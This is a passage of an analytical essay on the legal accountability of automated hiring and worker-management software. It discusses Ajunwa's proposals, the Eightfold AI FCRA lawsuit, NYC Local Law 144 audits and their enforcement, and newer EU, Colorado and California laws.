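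Another difficulty is that employers who fail to look for bias are usually careless, which is different from intending to discriminate. The distinction matters because Title VII plaintiffs can win compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. Ajunwa's best answer is that the inference of intent is only a starting point. An employer whose results show no bias could produce them and win, and only the employer has them.

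### Access to the file

In the *Cardozo* article, Ajunwa argues that hiring platforms should owe applicants a duty of loyalty. She builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that companies entrusted with people's data are "information fiduciaries", somewhat like doctors. She calls the platform a *tertius bifrons*, or two-faced third party, because it appears to serve both applicants and employers, but only the employer can have it customised. Lina Khan and David Pozen have published a sceptical analysis of Balkin's idea.

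Ajunwa's other proposal relies on an existing law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. The Act applies to "consumer reporting agencies", businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. These reports can cover someone's character or "personal characteristics", and the Act lists employment among their uses. Agencies must let people see their files and take reasonable steps to keep them accurate. In 2016, Pauline Kim and Erika Hanson examined how the Act applies to hiring software. Ajunwa argues that it covers companies such as Monster, which reserved the right to add information from public websites to job seekers' profiles, and Paycor, which turned résumés into standard profiles and gave employers access to background checks.

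Ajunwa argues that hiring platforms should answer for what customers do with their software because the platforms control how they capture, analyse and present each application. A toolmaker such as a firearms manufacturer has no comparable control over how buyers use its product.

File access would help most where the data is wrong. In Thompson v. San Antonio Retail Merchants Association (1982), a credit bureau's computer had given a man someone else's social security number and bad credit history. Such an error could keep one person from being hired without changing an audit's group averages. But applicants would see only their own files, so they could not compare pass rates. The Act also does not require agencies to disclose "risk scores or predictors", and a vendor could argue that this covers the score that led to a rejection.

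A case filed in January 2026 tests whether the Act applies to this kind of software. Two California job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are suing Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. They allege in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold gathers data such as social media profiles and location, scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and gives them no real chance to see or dispute the result. They also sue under two California laws, one on investigative consumer reports and one on unfair competition. Their FCRA claim does not require them to prove that the scores are biased, a difficulty that has held back discrimination suits.

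The case began in a state court and is now in federal court in Northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss the case. The company argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide themselves, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a July brief summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports.

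Much therefore depends on where Eightfold gets its data. The complaint quotes the company's own marketing, which describes analysing data from "public sources like career sites, job boards, and resume databases". Eightfold looks more like a credit bureau if it uses such data to score a particular applicant, but its argument is much stronger if it only reads the résumé the applicant sent. The plaintiffs also cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said the Act could cover scores of this kind. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to the legal website FindLaw.

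As of 1 October 2026, Mills still described the theory as untested, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss had been reported. The law firm ZwillGen expects that if the plaintiffs win, vendors could have to set up procedures for disputes and accuracy, and employers could have to notify applicants before rejecting them because of a score. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should decide whether to impose such duties. The plaintiffs can reasonably reply by pointing to the Act's broad wording, since Congress wrote it to cover more than credit scores.

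### Why explanations play a small part

Neither article's main proposals include a right to an explanation of why one was rejected, although Ajunwa agrees with the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg that explainable systems benefit everyone involved. Some of the scholars she cites doubt that such a right would help much. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, writing about the GDPR in 2017, argued that a right to an explanation was unlikely to fully remedy the harm algorithms do. Talia Gillis and Josh Simons wrote in 2019 that the focus on individual, technical explanations came from "an uncritical bent towards transparency". They wanted institutions to justify their design choices to regulators or other public bodies with real power.

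In the invented audit, the employer could truthfully tell each of the 85 rejected women that she lacked a licence or had a low availability score, but none of them would learn that women passed at half the rate of men. An applicant who did learn this could not change the software on her own. An auditor with everyone's results could find this sign of possible discrimination, and a regulator could order a correction.

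Audits cannot fully replace explanations. The Houston teachers wanted to know whether their own scores were right, and a finding that the system was fair on average would not have told them. Ajunwa's file-access proposal would let people check the facts a company holds about them, but it would not necessarily show how the software weighed those facts.

### Bargaining over data

Ajunwa also wants unions to negotiate over hiring software. They could bargain over what data it uses, how long the employer keeps that data and whether other companies can receive it. She is particularly concerned about "algorithmic blackballing", in which a rejected applicant's old profile is reused for other jobs or by other employers, even after the applicant has gained new qualifications. Pymetrics' reuse of game results is a mild, time-limited version of this.

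Unions could also insist that selection criteria have a proven connection to the job. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule recognise three kinds of proof: data showing that a test predicts performance, evidence that its content represents the work, or evidence that it measures traits the job needs. Playing lacrosse would be hard to justify as a criterion under any of these. Ajunwa cites a suggestion by David Savage and Richard Bales that employers use video games to measure such traits with less bias. The later pymetrics results suggest that games need auditing too.

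Bargaining has the narrowest reach of all her proposals. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and unions mainly represent people who already have the job. Ajunwa concedes that unions do not usually negotiate hiring criteria and may lack technical expertise. Employers can also refuse to bargain over some of these matters. In 1989 the National Labor Relations Board held that the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* did not have to bargain over drug tests for applicants, because applicants were not yet employees.

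Ajunwa's 2025 essay "AI and Captured Capital", in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, also proposes a role for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The agency's conventions could reach workers whom American law does not protect, but they bind only the countries that ratify them, and the United States has ratified very few.

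## What happened when employers were required to disclose

New York City has tried a limited version of the audits Ajunwa proposes. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers have counted how many employers visibly complied and examined whether applicants could understand what employers posted, but nobody has yet shown whether the law changed who gets hired.

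### What the New York law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, using the same ratio as the four-fifths guideline. The law leaves out age and disability, and it does not cover dismissal, pay or scheduling.

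Local Law 144 also does not require a tool to achieve any particular audit result. The city's rules give a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75 percent of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25 percent of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. The law would let the employer post that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

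At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use one and which characteristics it will assess. A general statement on the employer's careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer does not have to offer one. It also does not have to tell rejected applicants why the software scored them badly.

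In practice, employers decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law. The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose a bank and an insurer rent the same résumé-scoring software. The bank gives the score 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and a skills test, while the insurer weights all three equally. Only the bank needs an audit, and someone who applies to both has no way to learn this.

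### Why a missing notice proves little

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices in October and November 2023, as a determined applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

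The 95 percent of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the rules. It might be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. It might also have emailed its notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which one is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the study, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

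The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it tells us little about the shops and restaurants that prompted Ajunwa's research.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines would total at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit could cost far more, and a published disparity would help the plaintiffs. The privilege that protected Workday's bias tests is much harder to claim for a report on a public website.

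Applicants who did find a report would have learned little from it. None of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the employer collected. The law does not even require a report to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. Applicants also do not learn how biased the human alternative is, which makes it hard to choose sensibly between it and the automated tool.

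The study did find one sign of changed behaviour. An employer that used automated tools elsewhere said it had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The study could not determine whether this changed whom it hired.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search that found more audits and more low ratios. It collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53 percent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53 percent. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together.

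Missing data makes even the good results uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate must then lie between

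*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the higher one that it selected them all.

This range can be wide. In the city's own sample audit, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The calculation omits 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640 and the ratio would drop to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

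Under an extreme assumption about the applicants whose backgrounds were unknown, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that real applicants are unlikely to be distributed this way. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent. Ajunwa's electronic tear-off sheet would remove much of this uncertainty.

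Some audits could not have detected bias because the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is not enough real data. Other audits pool results from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue tools. The rules permit pooling, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Pooling can also hide disparities in particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics.

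### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and rechecked 32 companies that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already reviewed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI, conducts bias audits under the law, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

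The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, which may not all be violations. The gap is good evidence that the department's checks were superficial. The comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt note that the law allows such proactive work. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since an applicant who receives no notice does not know there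 is anything to complain about.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for businesses, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

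### What managers and workers understand

A notice is more useful if someone at the company can explain the software, but many managers cannot. For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90 percent of the American firms already used at least one algorithmic management tool. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but over a quarter said they could not easily follow the tools' logic, and a similar share said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

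The survey recorded managers' opinions. It did not test their understanding of the software or include workers' views on whether they could challenge it. Still, a manager who admits to not understanding a tool's logic is unlikely to give a dismissed worker a good explanation.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with British Uber drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which continually adjusts fares and pay, drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, while Uber's share of the fares rose. The drivers were volunteers and may not be typical, and comparing pay before and after a change cannot rule out other causes.

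A driver who noticed a bad month could not tell from their own account records whether Uber was taking more from everyone. Drivers found out by pooling their data with researchers' help, but knowing this did not by itself raise anyone's pay or give drivers a way to contest the price of a trip.

### Newer duties to explain and review

Several newer laws deal more directly with individual decisions.

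| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Notice | Reasons | Review or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Applicants and promotion candidates living in the city | Before use | No | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | People who work through platforms | Yes | Yes, for major decisions | Both |
| EU AI Act | Right to explanation originally set for August 2026; delay to related rules proposed | People affected by high-risk systems, including applicants | Yes | On request | No individual right to either |
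| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Applicants and employees | Before use | Yes | Both |
| California privacy rules | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 | Applicants and workers at covered businesses | Before use | On request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| California SB 947 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | With the decision | Data used, and a person to contact | Human review |

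Only New York's law requires an independent bias audit with published results.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber that assign work through apps, and requires transparency about their algorithms. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, explains that people must also make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Workers can demand written reasons for such decisions and have wrongful ones corrected. But EU countries have to write these duties into their own laws by 2 December 2026 (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress in August as slow. The Czech draft would bring in its key provisions only in January 2027, so a courier's rights may for now depend on the country.

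The AI Act applies more widely because it covers ordinary employers, and it classes most hiring software as high-risk. It entitles people to an explanation of the software's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the final choice. The GDPR right in the Uber, Ola and Dun & Bradstreet cases does not go that far. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for systems such as hiring software until as late as December 2027.

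Colorado passed a broad AI law focused on preventing discrimination in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect with one focused on transparency. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The new law covers job applicants as well as employees, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. It requires notice, a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct data and human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start date.

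California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They also allow a court hearing a discrimination claim to consider whether the employer tested for bias. This is a mild version of Ajunwa's "discrimination per se", since failing to test can count against the employer but does not shift the burden of proof.

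California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, covers dismissal and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the new bill, announced on 30 September 2026 that Newsom had signed it. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January.

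SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on software. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as personnel files. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says the employer must also tell the worker that it used AI, describe the data and name someone who can explain the decision. That would give a dismissed worker much more information than New York's law gives a rejected applicant. But if the reviewer is unwilling to overrule the software, the review will be symbolic, as Uber's were in the Amsterdam case.

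New York's scope problem could also recur. SB 947's notice depends on whether the employer relied "primarily" on software, and Colorado's law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. In both states, employers will first decide for themselves whether they meet that standard, and a worker who gets no notice will not know whether the law applied.

### Whether disclosure can change employers' power

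Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, objects to relying on transparency, even when employers comply fully. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), based on several years of research among ride-hailing drivers, she describes companies that use detailed data about workers to pay them different and unpredictable amounts for similar work. A driver who learned exactly how the formula worked would still have to accept the fare or log off, and drivers who need the money have little choice but to accept.

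Dubal also argues that existing law does not address many of these harms. American equal pay laws forbid paying a woman less because she is a woman, but they do not generally stop a company from paying a driver less because software predicts that the driver will accept it. Minimum wage laws do not protect drivers classified as independent contractors. Similarly, an employer could reject applicants whom its software expects to ask for a pay rise, and discrimination law would offer them little help unless this put a protected group at a disadvantage. If the employer disclosed the practice, these applicants would know why they were rejected, but the disclosure would not give them a legal claim.

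Dubal therefore wants a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination that workers cannot sign away. California has adopted a few such bans on other practices. The laws Newsom signed alongside SB 947 forbid employers from using AI to predict workers' emotional states or to collect data from their brains and nerves, according to the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

The best defence of disclosure is that it can help people other than the individual who receives it. Derek Mobley needed 100 rejections to make his case against Workday plausible, but a published audit showing an impact ratio of 0.6 could give a lawyer reason to investigate after one. A union that knows Uber's share of fares has risen can make a specific demand of the company. Wright and colleagues credit Local Law 144 with forcing employers to measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all.

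New York's ride-hailing industry offers a stronger example than its hiring law. The city required the companies to hand over their trip records. In 2018 the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used these records to estimate that about 85 percent of drivers earned less than a proposed pay floor, and the city adopted minimum pay rules later that year. Disclosure contributed to a change in pay because the companies had to give the data, in a form that could be analysed, to a regulator with the power to set a minimum. Dubal could fairly answer that the pay rule was what changed drivers' pay, but the city would have found it much harder to set or defend the rule without the records.
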